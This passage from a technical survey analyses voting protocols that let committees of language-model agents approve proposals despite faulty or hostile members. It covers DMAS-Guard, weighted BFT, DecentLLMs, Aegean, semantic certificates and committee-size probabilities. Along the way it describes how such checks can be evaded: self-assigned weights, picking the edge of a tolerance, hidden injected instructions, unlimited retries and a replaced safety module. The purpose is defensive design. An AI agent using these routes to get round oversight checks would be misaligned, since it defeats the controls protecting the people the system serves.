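*DMAS-Guard*, an anonymous, undated manuscript in conference format with no known published version, gives a detailed version of this arrangement. Its design can be judged on its logic, but its measurements deserve little weight. *SolidWall*, another anonymous draft, describes the same design under a different name, and five of its accuracy figures are exactly one or two points lower than the corresponding ones in *DMAS-Guard*. Of the 20 accuracies that *DMAS-Guard* reports for its defence across four models, 13 match, to two decimals, figures that Wang and colleagues report for MAS-Shield, which works differently.

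Each agent has a reasoning core and a "Mandatory Safety Module". The reasoning core is a language model that writes the agent's own proposals and, when the lottery draws the agent for a committee, judges other agents' proposals. The module is ordinary deterministic code that treats everything the model writes as tentative. A proposal takes effect only after the module has collected enough signed approvals from the committee.

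Each member's model reads the proposal and the shared context, then estimates the probability that the proposal is valid. The agent approves if the estimate reaches a fixed cut-off, ρ. The module counts each approval as one vote, however confident the model was. This prevents a faulty agent from outweighing several honest ones by claiming a confidence of 1.0, as it could in CP-WBFT.

The cut-off can't correct for a model that judges answers poorly. In a small test on 50 questions, DMAS-Guard's auditing model gave subtly wrong answers a probability above 0.6. The manuscript relies on a larger committee to outvote such mistakes, which works only if the members do not all make the same ones.

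### Committing, rejecting and timing out

With a committee of seven and τ = 5, the module can close a vote in three ways:

- Commit: five approvals arrive within the time window. The two remaining votes no longer matter.
- Early rejection: a third member rejects the proposal. At most four members can still approve, so the module discards the proposal at once.
- Timeout: the window closes with, for example, four approvals, two rejections and one member silent. The proposal fails.

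Once r of the m members have rejected a proposal, at most m − r can approve it, so it cannot reach the threshold τ if r > m − τ. Rejecting it at that point saves time without changing the outcome, but only if votes are final. If a member could withdraw a rejection, or sign both an approval and a rejection, the module would need another rule, such as counting only the first valid vote.

DMAS-Guard is inconsistent about the threshold. One passage requires more than τ approvals, while another lets the module commit with exactly τ. Only the second fits the early-rejection rule. The difference is large in small committees. In the manuscript's main test, with four members and τ = 3, the first rule would require a unanimous vote, so a single faulty member could block every proposal.

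When a proposal fails, the module prompts the model to write a new one. The manuscript sets no limit on attempts, which helps a hostile proposer. Suppose a harmful proposal has a 2% chance of passing any one committee. After 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The module therefore needs to cap the attempts for each question and then send the question to another proposer or to a person.

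Changing the proposer can also fail. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* explains that systems that depend on one leader at a time fail repeatedly if several malicious leaders serve in a row, and that attackers can target the leader. Choosing proposers at random limits the delay. If a third of the agents are faulty, the chance of drawing five faulty proposers in a row is about 0.4%.

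When more than one module counts approvals, the time window can leave honest agents with different decisions. Suppose the fifth approval reaches agent A's module just before the window closes and agent B's module just after. A commits the proposal and B discards it, although nobody is faulty. To prevent this, the group has to treat the five signed approvals as the decision. B must accept them when they arrive late, and the group must not decide the same question differently in the meantime. If a second committee takes up the question after a timeout, it first has to find out how the earlier committee voted, much as a new primary collects records from the other replicas in Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance. DMAS-Guard does not describe such a step. A system can avoid the problem by letting one counter announce the result, but then everyone has to trust that counter.

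### What has to be trusted

In DMAS-Guard, the module that counts the votes on a proposal belongs to the proposing agent. This is reasonable if the model is the only part that can go wrong. An instruction planted in the proposer's documents may corrupt its answer, but the code still waits for τ approvals.

A hostile operator, however, controls the machine and can replace the module with one that commits after two approvals or none. The manuscript calls the module a "verifiable local trust anchor", but gives other agents no way to verify it. Its threat model focuses on attacks on the language model, and it leaves stronger protection of the module to future work.

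Other agents can remove much of this risk by recounting. If the proposer has to publish the signed votes, every recipient can check the signatures and count the approvals. A hostile proposer can't forge approvals from members whose keys it does not have. Hiding rejections doesn't help it, because five approvals out of seven are enough whatever the other two members decided. Each signature has to cover the question, the attempt number and the exact text of the proposal. Otherwise the proposer could collect approvals for a harmless proposal and attach them to a harmful one. Code can tie each signature to this content with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does.

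Recounting leaves several things that the group still has to trust:

- **The list of members.** Recipients must know which agents the lottery drew, or a hostile proposer could present approvals from agents it controls. This depends on the method of drawing the committee.
- **The signing keys.** The module should hold an agent's key, and the model should never see it. An injected instruction might otherwise get the model to reveal the key.
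- **Each member's own module.** Nobody outside can tell whether a signed approval reflects the model's judgement or an operator's edit. The designer has to count a member with an altered module towards f.
- **The system that carries out the decision.** The committee can stop only actions that have to pass through it.

He and Yu's service account shows why the last item matters. If the agent that requests write access already holds an administrator's password, it can grant itself access without asking the committee. The cluster's permission system should therefore check the signed approvals and refuse any change that lacks them. That check has to run on a machine that the requesting agent and its operator cannot alter.

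Special hardware could reduce the need to trust members' modules. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, so a member could use one to show that nobody had modified its module. Zero-knowledge proofs could serve a similar purpose, since they let one party prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. The anonymous paper mentions both and warns that they add considerable computation and communication. Neither technique checks the model's judgement, so neither helps against an injected instruction.

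## Collecting votes on answers that are worded differently

Code can count votes only if it can tell which ones support the same answer. Classical protocols compare replies byte by byte, so two replies match only if they are identical. Language-model agents often word their replies differently even when they agree. Asked for the result of a football match, one agent may write "Spain won 2–1" and another "Spain, by two goals to one".

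A committee can avoid comparing differently worded answers by having every member vote on a single text. It can also adopt a rule for which answers count as the same, or score several answers and pick one. A faulty agent can interfere with each method in different ways.

### A yes-or-no vote on one text

In DMAS-Guard, all members vote on one fixed text, so nobody has to compare wordings. Each member approves the text if its model's estimate reaches the cut-off ρ. With a trusted counter, such a vote tolerates faults in fewer than half of the members if the honest members vote alike.

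Such a vote also settles whether the group should act at all, which replication does not. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a valid command to delete the only usable backup, a command that Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance would copy correctly to every machine.

The outcome can depend heavily on the cut-off ρ. Suppose τ is five and seven members estimate the probability that a proposal is valid at 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.35. The proposal passes with five approvals if ρ is 0.7, but fails with four if ρ is 0.75. One model's 0.8 may mean about the same as another's 0.6, so a committee that mixes models needs a separate cut-off for each. The designer can set each cut-off by testing the model on proposals that people have already checked.

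A yes-or-no vote is a poor way to find the best answer, since a mediocre proposal passes if enough members find it acceptable. Confident wording may also mislead a member that only reads the proposal. A member can guard against this by working out its own answer first, but then it needs a way to compare that answer with the proposal.

### Rules for when two answers count as the same

GenLayer is a blockchain whose programs can call language models and read web pages, so different machines that run the same program may get different results. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* explains how the machines agree on one. A proposer runs the program and publishes a result. The other machines, called validators, each run a check that returns true or false, and the result is accepted if a majority return true. Otherwise another proposer tries, and if the validators still can't agree, the transaction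 changes nothing. Anyone can appeal an accepted result to a larger set of validators.

The program's developer writes the check or picks a ready-made one. There are five main kinds:

- Exact equality: the validator repeats the task and accepts only an identical result. This works for data that code can put into a standard form, for example by sorting the fields alphabetically.
- Selected fields: the validator repeats the task and compares only the fields that matter. For a football match, the winner and the score must be the same, but the written analysis may differ.
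- Numerical tolerance: a price may differ by 2%, or a quality score out of ten by one point. A score of zero means rejection, so if either side gives zero, the other must too.
- Comparison by a model: the validator repeats the task and asks a language model whether the two results are equivalent under a rule that the developer wrote in plain language.
- Judgment against the source: the validator doesn't write an answer of its own. It reads the same source as the proposer and judges the result against fixed criteria, such as whether a summary includes anything that the article does not.

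GenLayer recommends custom checks in code for most programs. It recommends judging an answer against the source only for open-ended results such as summaries, where two good answers may have little in common.

Using a model to compare answers is the most flexible way to match them, but its errors are hard to predict. The model's instructions have to spell out what counts as a match. For example, a prompt in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tells a judge model to treat abbreviations, spelling variants and equivalent phrasing as the same answer, but not answers that give a different date, number or name, or that overlap only in part. In that design, a single judge compares all the agents' answers, so anyone who misleads the judge controls the outcome. GenLayer's validators each run their own comparison, but they all read the proposer's text, so one instruction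 hidden in it could reach every validator's model.

The developer's rule can also be too weak. GenLayer warns against checks that look only at format. Its example of such a check accepts any result labelled "authentic", "suspicious" or "inconclusive" that has a confidence between 0 and 100 and a summary. A hostile proposer can get a false result past this check without accomplices, because all the honest validators run it and return true.

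Even a sound check covers only the fields it compares. In GenLayer's football example, the program stores the proposer's written analysis although no validator has compared it with anything. A hostile proposer could report the right score and attach a false explanation, or an injected instruction for the next agent to read the record. A program can avoid this by storing only the fields the validators compared.

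Tolerances have a different weakness, because a hostile proposer can choose any score within them. If every honest validator would give a submission 7 out of 10 and the tolerance is one point, the proposer can publish 6 or 8 and still win the vote. If the program pays out at 8, publishing an 8 triggers a payment that a 7 would not. The check should therefore also require the proposer's and validator's scores to fall on the same side of the payment threshold.

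Unlike equality, similarity is also not transitive, so A can be similar to B and B to C without A being similar to C. If validators accept any score within one point of their own, two who gave scores of 5 and 7 would both accept a 6 but reject each other's scores. The accepted result can therefore depend on who proposes first, even when everyone is honest.

### Weighted votes on one agent's answer

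All these checks give each validator one vote. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, an article in an IEEE journal, give more weight to agents that answer well and behave reliably. Their system, the Trusted Multi-LLM Network, works as follows:

1. The agent that receives the user's question becomes the proposer. It writes an answer and sends it to the others along with the question.
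2. Each of the others writes its own answer and compares the two. It votes 0 if it thinks its own is better and 1 otherwise.
3. The proposer adds up the weights of the agents that voted 1, including its own. If they exceed two thirds of the total, it sends out a proof based on their signatures.
4. The others check the proof and confirm it. The answer becomes final once agents with more than two thirds of the weight have confirmed.

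The weight of agent j is

W_j = αA_j + βB_j, with α + β = 1.

A_j is the agent's share of the total quality score, and B_j is its share of the total trust score. An agent with 30% of the quality and 10% of the trust has 20% of the weight when α and β are both one half.

A vote of 1 means that the voter could not do better, not that it judged the answer correct. Suppose seven agents with equal weights rank all the answers alike. If the proposer's answer is third best, two agents vote against it and five for it. Five sevenths is more than two thirds, so it wins. Even if all seven answers are wrong, the least bad one passes easily.

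The greater danger is that the proposer sets the weights. Suppose two of seven agents are faulty, which is within the one-third limit, and one of them is the proposer. It can assign 34% of the weight to itself and 34% to the other faulty agent, giving them 68% together, enough to pass anything. Luo and colleagues describe no step in which the other agents check the weights. Their safety proof assumes that f faulty agents hold f/n of the weight, so it doesn't cover this attack.

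Even with honestly calculated weights, an agent can answer well for weeks and then use its earned weight to get one bad answer accepted. Code that everyone can run should calculate the weights from past questions with known answers, and the designer has to apply the one-third limit to weight rather than the number of agents.

Successive faulty proposers also cause delay here, as they do whenever a group votes on one agent's answer at a time. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park simulated the worst case, in which all the faulty proposers come first. The time to a decision grew almost in proportion to the number of faulty proposers. Three in a row waste three rounds, or nine in a debate-style system that allows each proposer three attempts.

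There is little evidence for the weighting. The quality scores came from fifteen volunteers who rated the answers of ten models, but Luo and colleagues drew the trust scores from an assumed distribution. Their measure of "consensus security" is the probability that a proposal gets more than two thirds of the weight, whether or not it deserves to pass, so agents that approved everything would score perfectly.

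In a smaller but more informative test on real answers, four models wrote instructions for avoiding a collision in each of 20 road accidents, then voted on them. Volunteers rated the chosen instructions 92.25 out of 100 on average, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models. Luo and colleagues mention no attacker in this test, so it suggests only that honest models can recognise each other's better answers.

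### Scoring several answers at once

Jo and Park propose DecentLLMs, which needs no proposer. It has two groups of agents, workers and evaluators:

1. The workers answer the question in parallel without communicating. Each sends its answer through a broadcast protocol, which ensures that all the evaluators receive the same text.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20. They cover contradictions of known facts, invented facts, failure to follow the instructions, departures from the context and faulty logic. A higher score is always better.
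3. The evaluators exchange their scores through the same kind of broadcast. Each then combines the scores for every answer with a geometric median and picks the answer with the best result.

The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median.

Suppose four evaluators score an answer on two criteria, facts and logic. Three honest ones give (18, 16), (16, 18) and (18, 18), and a faulty one gives (0, 0). The faulty evaluator lowers the average by more than four points on each criterion, to (13, 13). The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all four scores, is (17, 17). It lies on the line segment between (0, 0) and (18, 18) and on the one between (18, 16) and (16, 18), so no other point has a smaller total distance to either pair.

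If the faulty evaluator had given (5, 5) instead, the median would still be (17, 17). A score's effect on the median depends on its direction from the median, not its distance, so an evaluator can't move the median further by giving a more extreme score in the same direction.

The method assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that most evaluators are honest. Jo and Park state the exact limit in two ways, one allowing six faulty evaluators out of 15 and the other seven. In their test, the group picked a correct answer with six faulty evaluators, but with seven it chose a faulty worker's answer, although the other eight were honest.

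Two features of the median may explain this. Honest evaluators rarely give identical scores, so their pulls on the median partly cancel, while faulty evaluators can all pull it towards the same point. The median's usual guarantee, that a minority cannot move the result arbitrarily far, also offers little protection on a scale that ends at 20.

Jo and Park's accuracy test used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The workers ran small and mid-sized open models, and most of the evaluators ran stronger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-o3. DecentLLMs answered 71 questions correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a two-thirds vote on one proposal and 50 for a majority vote, but they did not run those two protocols. They assumed that the proposer always offered the lowest-ranked answer that could still win, such as the third best of seven under a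 two-thirds vote. Real proposers would often do better. Jo and Park don't report how many questions the evaluators could have answered alone.

The scores can be very unreliable. In one example, eight honest evaluators and one faulty one scored ten answers. The winner, with a combined score of 88.2 out of 100, was correct, but a wrong answer came fourth with 83.0 and a correct one got only 55.6. The honest evaluators' scores for that correct answer ranged from 19 to 100.

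Such disagreement gives faulty evaluators more influence, because close rankings are easier to change. With three to six faulty evaluators, some honest workers' answers already ranked below the faulty worker's. Jo and Park acknowledge that the faulty answers in these tests were easy to mark down because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. Answers written to look convincing would be a harder test.

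### Agreement that lasts while agents revise

In DecentLLMs the workers never see each other's answers. Other systems let agents read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, which can correct mistakes but means that an early majority may not last. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025, preprint) gives an example in which three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading each other's reasoning, one of them notices an arithmetic error, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A protocol that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer, 17.

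The Aegean protocol replaces the classical requirement of a single common decision with two requirements about quality. First, its output must be at least as good as the best initial answer within some majority of the agents. If three of five agents are strong, every majority includes a strong one, so the output must be at least as good as a strong agent's answer. If only two are strong, the three weak agents form a majority, and the output need only be as good as the best of their answers. Second, the protocol may output several answers over time, provided that none is worse than those before it.

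Aegean stops once an answer has had the support of at least α agents for β rounds in a row. With α and β both set to two, the 17 in the example has enough support for only one round. The count starts again when two agents answer 13, and the protocol stops if at least two still answer 13 in the next round. Ruan and colleagues compare answers by exact match, by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) or with a judge model. The stopping rule therefore has the weaknesses of whichever comparison it uses.

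In Aegean, one agent coordinates the rounds and needs answers from only a majority of the agents. The software counts matching answers as they arrive. Once enough agents agree and the answer has lasted long enough, the software cancels the model calls still running. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round on average, the middle one 29.4 and the slowest 370.6. If the two faster models agree, a round can end after about 30 seconds instead of six minutes. Leaving out one model permanently would not achieve this, because the slowest model changed from round to round.

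Waiting for a second round raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 85% with β = 1 to about 98% with β = 2. Accuracy stayed at about 98% up to β = 4, but time per problem doubled between β = 1 and β = 4, so Ruan and colleagues chose β = 2. With five agents on olympiad problems, accuracy levelled off at about 43% once α reached three, a majority.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that an agent that reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, and Llama 3.1-8B, a weak one, read each other's answers. On the examination problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4% and DeepSeek's from 70% to 72%. Ruan and colleagues see this as support for the assumption, but it contradicts the strict version that their proof uses. DeepSeek's answers were right on 70%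 of the problems, so on at least 15% of all the problems Llama must have read a correct answer and still been wrong. In the tournament test by Lee and colleagues, four strong agents that had each solved every problem also did worse after exchanging messages with adversaries.

Aegean tolerates agents that crash or stall, as long as a majority keep working, but not agents that lie. A hostile coordinator could announce any answer. With α = 2 among three agents, one liar needs to persuade only one honest agent for two rounds. A liar that replies quickly also gets into every early count, while the protocol cancels slower honest agents. The method therefore suits agents under one operator who trusts them all.

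### A certificate for shared reasoning

Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, a preprint, ask whether a group that includes liars can certify that its members agree on their reasons as well as their verdict. Each of n agents, at most f of them faulty, fills in a form with a verdict, a confidence, the evidence it used and its reasoning. In their experiments ten agents, two of them faulty, judged whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The protocol has three possible outcomes:

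- Semantic commit: at least 2f + 1 agents give the same verdict and their forms are close in meaning. The certificate covers the verdict and a numerical summary of the meaning.
- Verdict commit: at least 2f + 1 agents give the same verdict, and it leads the runner-up by at least one vote, but their reasoning differs too much. The certificate covers only the verdict.
- Abort: neither condition holds, and the protocol records why.

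The protocol measures closeness by computing an embedding of each form. Forms with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the protocol looks for a core of forms whose embeddings are within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central form's embedding. It combines the core's embeddings with a geometric median, rounds the result and has the agents sign a hash of the rounded result.

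The certificate shows that 2f + 1 different agents signed the same result, so at least f + 1 of them were honest. With ten agents and f = 2, a certificate needs five signatures. Two sets of five need not overlap, so the usual quorum argument doesn't rule out conflicting certificates. Xu and colleagues instead use a reliable broadcast to give all honest agents the same forms. Each agent then computes the outcome with the same code and signs only once.

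A valid certificate may still carry the wrong verdict. In one of the experiments, five honest agents answered "insufficient" and three answered "support". The two faulty agents also chose "support", and the protocol broke the five-to-five tie in favour of "support" and issued a semantic commit for the honest minority's answer. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote for a semantic commit too.

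Only a lead of more than f votes guarantees that the winner also leads among the honest agents. If the winner leads by three and two of its votes are faulty, it is still ahead without them. With a lead of two, the faulty votes could account for the whole difference. However, requiring a larger lead results in fewer decisions. When the two faulty agents could read the honest agents' forms before sending their own, the protocol reached a decision on 92% of 50 tasks with a required lead of one, but only 64% with a required lead of three.

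Checking the reasoning does not make the verdict any safer. A core of similar forms can guarantee the verdict only if it contains more than (n + f)/2 agents, which is seven of the ten. The other verdicts then have at most three votes between them, so the winner leads by at least four, and a simple vote count would also guarantee it. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. In their experiment, the full protocol and a certified majority vote with the same guarantee decided the same tasks.

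The check on meaning can add a record of the reasons for the decision, but whether it does depends on the comparison method. Xu and colleagues tested attacks that kept the right verdict and corrupted only the reasoning. Honest agents phrased their reasons so differently that one in ten was more than 0.99 radians from the centre of the honest group, well outside the radius of 0.65. Many of the attacks fell inside that radius.

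Changing how answers were compared helped more than any change to the protocol. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest forms, the embedding method caught 0% to 8% of attacks, while a fixed rule that compared the wording caught 38% to 80%. The rule also gives identical results on every machine, whereas the embeddings differed slightly between two computing environments, which can be enough to change a hash. A stricter form reduced the spread among honest agents about twentyfold, although that result comes from only eight tasks.

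The protocol also had a problem with chains, in which each form is close to its neighbour but the two ends may be far apart. Its software accepted them, and five of 73 semantic commits had no central form close to all the others. Xu and colleagues' specification already contains a test for a central form, and they recommend enforcing it.

### Choosing a method by type of decision

The table matches each type of decision with a way of collecting votes.

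| Decision | Method | Faulty members it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse an action | Yes-or-no vote on the exact text | Fewer than half, with a trusted counter | Result depends on each model's cut-off |
| Establish a fact or choose a category | Each member works out its own answer; code compares selected fields | Fewer than half, with a trusted counter | Fields that nobody compares |
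| Agree on a price or score | The same, with a numerical tolerance | Fewer than half, with a trusted counter | Proposer can pick the edge of the tolerance |
| Accept a summary or other free text | Each member judges it against the source and fixed criteria | Fewer than half, with a trusted counter | Instructions hidden in the text |
| Find the best of several answers | Parallel answers, scores combined by geometric median | Six of 15 evaluators in Jo and Park's test | Honest evaluators disagree widely |
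| Solve a hard problem with trusted agents | Discussion until an answer keeps its support | Crashes only, in fewer than half | A persuasive wrong answer |
| Reach a verdict that others will audit | Signed certificate and a lead of more than f votes | Fewer than one third | More tasks end without a decision |

A builder should use the narrowest answer format that the decision allows. For a refund request, for example, each member can fill in "pay" or "refuse" and an amount, and code can compare those fields and ignore the explanations. Weighted votes can replace equal ones in any row that involves counting votes, as long as the proposer doesn't set the weights and the faulty members' share of the weight stays within the limit.

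Some decisions need both scoring and a yes-or-no vote. A committee that has to write and then carry out a plan can first score several drafts. Scoring picks a winner even when all the drafts are bad, so the committee can then vote on whether to accept the winner's exact text.

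## Choosing the committee's size and voting threshold

Every voting method works only if the committee has few enough faulty members, but an unlucky draw can select too many even when the whole group is within the one-third limit. If 15 of 50 agents are faulty, a committee of four has 1.2 faulty members on average but may have three or even four.

A committee is captured if its faulty members can reach τ approvals by themselves. It is blocked if they can prevent τ approvals by refusing to approve, which takes m − τ + 1 of them. A captured committee can pass a harmful proposal, whereas a blocked one can only stop a good proposal, so the group loses time.

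### The odds of a bad draw

Let X be the number of faulty members in a committee of m, drawn from n agents of which f are faulty. If every possible committee is equally likely, X follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = k) = C(f, k) × C(n − f, m − k) / C(n, m)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator is the number of committees with exactly k faulty members, and the denominator is the number of all possible committees. The probability of capture is the sum of these terms from k = τ to k = m. The formula assumes that an attacker can neither influence the draw nor corrupt members after seeing who was drawn.

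*DMAS-Guard* uses the same formula for its random committees and adds a simpler upper bound, which holds when τ/m is larger than f/n:

P(capture) ≤ exp(−2m(τ/m − f/n)²)

With 50 agents, 15 of them faulty, a committee of four and τ = 3, there are C(50, 4) = 230,300 possible committees. The captured ones are easy to count:

- Committees with exactly three faulty members: C(15, 3) × C(35, 1) = 455 × 35 = 15,925.
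- Committees with four: C(15, 4) = 1,365.

In total, 17,290 committees are captured, or 7.5% of all possible committees. The bound gives exp(−1.62), or 20%, so it holds but is about 2.6 times the exact value.

Two faulty members are enough to block this committee. Another 62,475 committees have exactly two, so the probability of blocking is 79,765 out of 230,300, or 34.6%.

These are probabilities for a single decision, and a working group makes many. Over 20 decisions, with a new committee drawn for each, the chance that at least one committee is captured is 1 − 0.925²⁰, or about 79%. On average, about seven of the 20 will be blocked. An attacker who can submit a proposal at any time needs only one captured committee.

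*DMAS-Guard* argues that honesty becomes an attacker's best strategy because the probability of capture falls exponentially as the committee grows. This holds for large committees, but when the probability of capture is 7.5%, an attempt is profitable on average if the gain from one captured decision is more than about 13 times the cost of the attempt. Approving a large payment could easily meet that condition.

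The result also depends heavily on how many agents are faulty. With ten faulty agents out of 50, the same committee is captured 2.2% of the time and blocked 17.4% of the time. With five, the figures are 0.2% and 4.5%. A designer who assumes five faulty agents when there are 15 underestimates the risk of capture by a factor of 38.

The main experiments in *DMAS-Guard* cannot reveal this risk because they used eight agents, only one of them malicious, with a committee of four and τ = 3. One malicious agent can neither capture nor block such a committee. Another test used 50 agents, 30% of them malicious. Accuracy on commonsense questions was 76–79%, compared with 82–85% when no agent was malicious. The manuscript does not report the committee size for that test or how often malicious agents captured a committee.

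### Trading capture against blocking

Raising τ makes capture harder and blocking easier. The table shows the effect for a committee of four in the same group of 50.

| Approvals needed (τ) | Captured | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 34.6% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 77.3% |

No threshold makes both risks small, so the committee has to grow. *DMAS-Guard* tested committees of up to 13 members, with thresholds slightly above two thirds, against subtly wrong answers. It found that larger committees resisted better. For the group of 50 with 15 faulty agents, the formula gives these probabilities for the same sizes and thresholds:

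| Members (m) | Approvals needed (τ) | Captured | Blocked | At least one capture in 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7.5% | 34.6% | 79% |
| 7 | 5 | 2.0% | 34.8% | 33% |
| 10 | 7 | 0.45% | 34.1% | 9% |
| 13 | 9 | 0.08% | 33.0% | 1.6% |

Capture quickly becomes rare as committees grow, but about a third of committees are still blocked because the threshold is about 70% of the committee and 70% of the agents are honest. A committee of 13 has 9.1 honest members on average and needs nine approvals, so it is blocked if it has even slightly fewer honest members than average. A larger committee reduces both risks only if τ/m is well above the faulty share and well below the honest share. With 13 members and a simple majority (τ = 7), capture and blocking each have a probability of 3.6%.

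A simple majority is safe only with a trusted counter. Without one, each of the X faulty members can approve two contradictory proposals, and both can pass if m + X votes is at least 2τ. With four members and τ = 3, two faulty members are enough, so the 34.6% risk of delay is then also a risk of contradictory decisions.

Designers who can't rely on a trusted counter usually set the voting threshold τ just above two thirds of the committee and try to keep the faulty members below one third. For committees of 4, 7, 10 and so on, meeting both conditions prevents faulty members from blocking a decision or getting contradictory decisions approved.

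Another option is to accept frequent blocking and draw a new committee each time. In a group of 50 with 15 faulty agents, the faulty agents capture a committee of ten that must be unanimous in about three of every ten million draws. But one faulty member can block the committee, and 98% of committees contain at least one. A good proposal would need an average of about 56 draws to reach an entirely honest committee. Each draw also gives an attacker another chance, so the probability of capture over 56 draws rises to about 16 in a million.

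Blockchain designers have used a milder version of this idea. *The Power of Random Choice*, a master's thesis (Granström and Olsson, 2026), describes GearBox, a protocol whose committees are large enough to stay safe but small enough to stall sometimes. A separate blockchain, which does not stall, detects the stall and draws a new committee with different parameters. An agent group could do the same, as long as it limits the number of redraws per proposal.

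### How many members are enough

The bound can also be turned round to find a sufficient committee size. Suppose the designer wants the faulty members to stay below one third of the committee except once in a million draws. Replacing τ/m with 1/3 and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(1,000,000) / (2(1/3 − f/n)²), where ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8.

If 20% of the agents are faulty, the gap between 1/3 and 0.2 is 0.133. The square of the gap is 0.0178, and dividing 13.8 by twice that square gives 389 members. Halving the gap would quadruple the required size, so it grows quickly as the faulty share approaches one third.

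These sizes are sufficient but larger than necessary. The table compares them with the smallest sizes that meet the target. Those come from the binomial distribution for a very large pool, where each seat is in effect an independent draw, and from the hypergeometric formula for the two small pools.

| Faulty share | Sufficient by the bound | Exact, very large pool | Exact, pool of 100 | Exact, group of 50 |
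|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 127 | 55 | 28 | 16 |
| 20% | 389 | 229 | 61 | 31 |
| 30% | 6,217 | about 4,340 | 91 | 46 |

The group of 50 needs 3f + 1 members in every row. With 15 faulty agents, that is a committee of 46, which leaves out only four agents and can never be one-third faulty because a third of 46 is more than 15. A committee of 43 still has a 6.7% chance of failing. Random selection therefore doesn't help here, because a safe committee has to be so large that no draw can go wrong.

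A group of tens of agents must either accept weak guarantees or put nearly every question to nearly every member. A four-member committee may still be good enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, or if a larger committee can hear appeals. Sampling is worthwhile in large pools. With 10,000 agents, 20% of them faulty, a committee of 229 is enough, which is just over 2% of the pool. The same size would be enough for a pool of a million.

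A trusted counter allows much smaller committees, because faulty members then only have to make up less than half of the committee. In a very large pool, the exact sizes for the same one-in-a-million target are 23 members if 10% of the agents are faulty, 51 if 20% are and 131 if 30% are. The group of 50 with 15 faulty agents would need a committee of 31, which is 2f + 1.

The target probability of a captured committee should depend on how many decisions the group will make. The chance of at least one capture is at most the number of decisions multiplied by the chance of capture in each. A group that makes 1,000 decisions a day and accepts a 1% risk of capture over a year therefore needs a probability of at most about one in 36 million per decision.

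### Algorand's committees

Algorand is a public blockchain that uses randomly chosen committees to agree on each new block of transactions. Algorand's *Security Model* assumes that honest users hold at least 80% of the online stake (the currency held by users who take part) in every round. It notes that a smaller honest share would require larger committees.

In *Analyzing the Real-World Security of the Algorand Blockchain*, Benhamouda, Blum and colleagues studied the protocol as it ran in 2023. Algorand's committee lottery draws units of currency rather than people, so someone with 5% of the stake gets about 5% of the seats. It decides on each unit independently, so the size of a committee varies around an expected value. Benhamouda and colleagues assume at least 10¹² units, enough for the binomial distribution to fit almost perfectly.

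The table lists four of the committees that vote on each block, with the average number of faulty and honest seats in each if 20% of the stake is faulty.

| What the committee votes on | Expected size | Votes needed | Faulty seats | Honest seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting one proposed block | 2,990 | 2,267 | 598 | 2,392 |
| Making that block final | 1,500 | 1,112 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Reporting that support arrived late | 500 | 320 | 100 | 400 |
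| Giving up on the current attempt | 6,000 | 4,560 | 1,200 | 4,800 |

Algorand sets its voting thresholds far above the usual number of faulty seats and only slightly below the usual number of honest ones. For example, faulty members would need nearly four times their usual number of seats to reach the threshold on their own in the committee that makes a block final. But if all the faulty members of that committee refuse to vote, the honest ones fall short of the threshold in roughly one draw in 200. Algorand can tolerate this because it retries after a failed attempt.

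Benhamouda and colleagues calculated that, with 20% of the stake corrupted, the probability that any committee in one attempt has too many faulty members for safety is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The probability that two different committees make contradictory decisions is at most 2⁻¹²⁰ per attempt. They allowed for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts to agree on a block, so the probability that safety fails for that block is at most 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 million billion.

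Benhamouda and colleagues' results for liveness are weaker. For three of the committees, including the one that gives up on an attempt, they could only show that the chance of drawing too few honest members is at most 1 in 4,096 or 1 in 65,536. Over many attempts, these bounds are too weak to give a useful guarantee that the protocol finishes on a partially synchronous network. They suggest that larger committees would fix this, and leave open whether a better proof could do so without changing the sizes.

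The simple bound explains most of Algorand's numbers. If 20% of the pool is faulty, a committee needs 2,496 members to keep its faulty share below one third with a failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. That is close to the 2,990 members of the Algorand committee that supports a block. A group of agents rarely needs such a small failure probability, but it also rarely has a pool of thousands, and its members make a model call for each vote, while Algorand's mostly check signatures.

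### Smaller committees from better calculations

Each member costs money, so several recent papers calculate committee sizes more exactly to try to reduce them. *Towards Practical Committee Sizes in YOSO MPC* (Kędzior, Mielniczuk and Venturi, 2026) reports a 70–80% improvement over the estimates in an influential 2020 paper. Its committees compute jointly on secret data and each member speaks only once, so the sizes do not apply directly to committees that vote.

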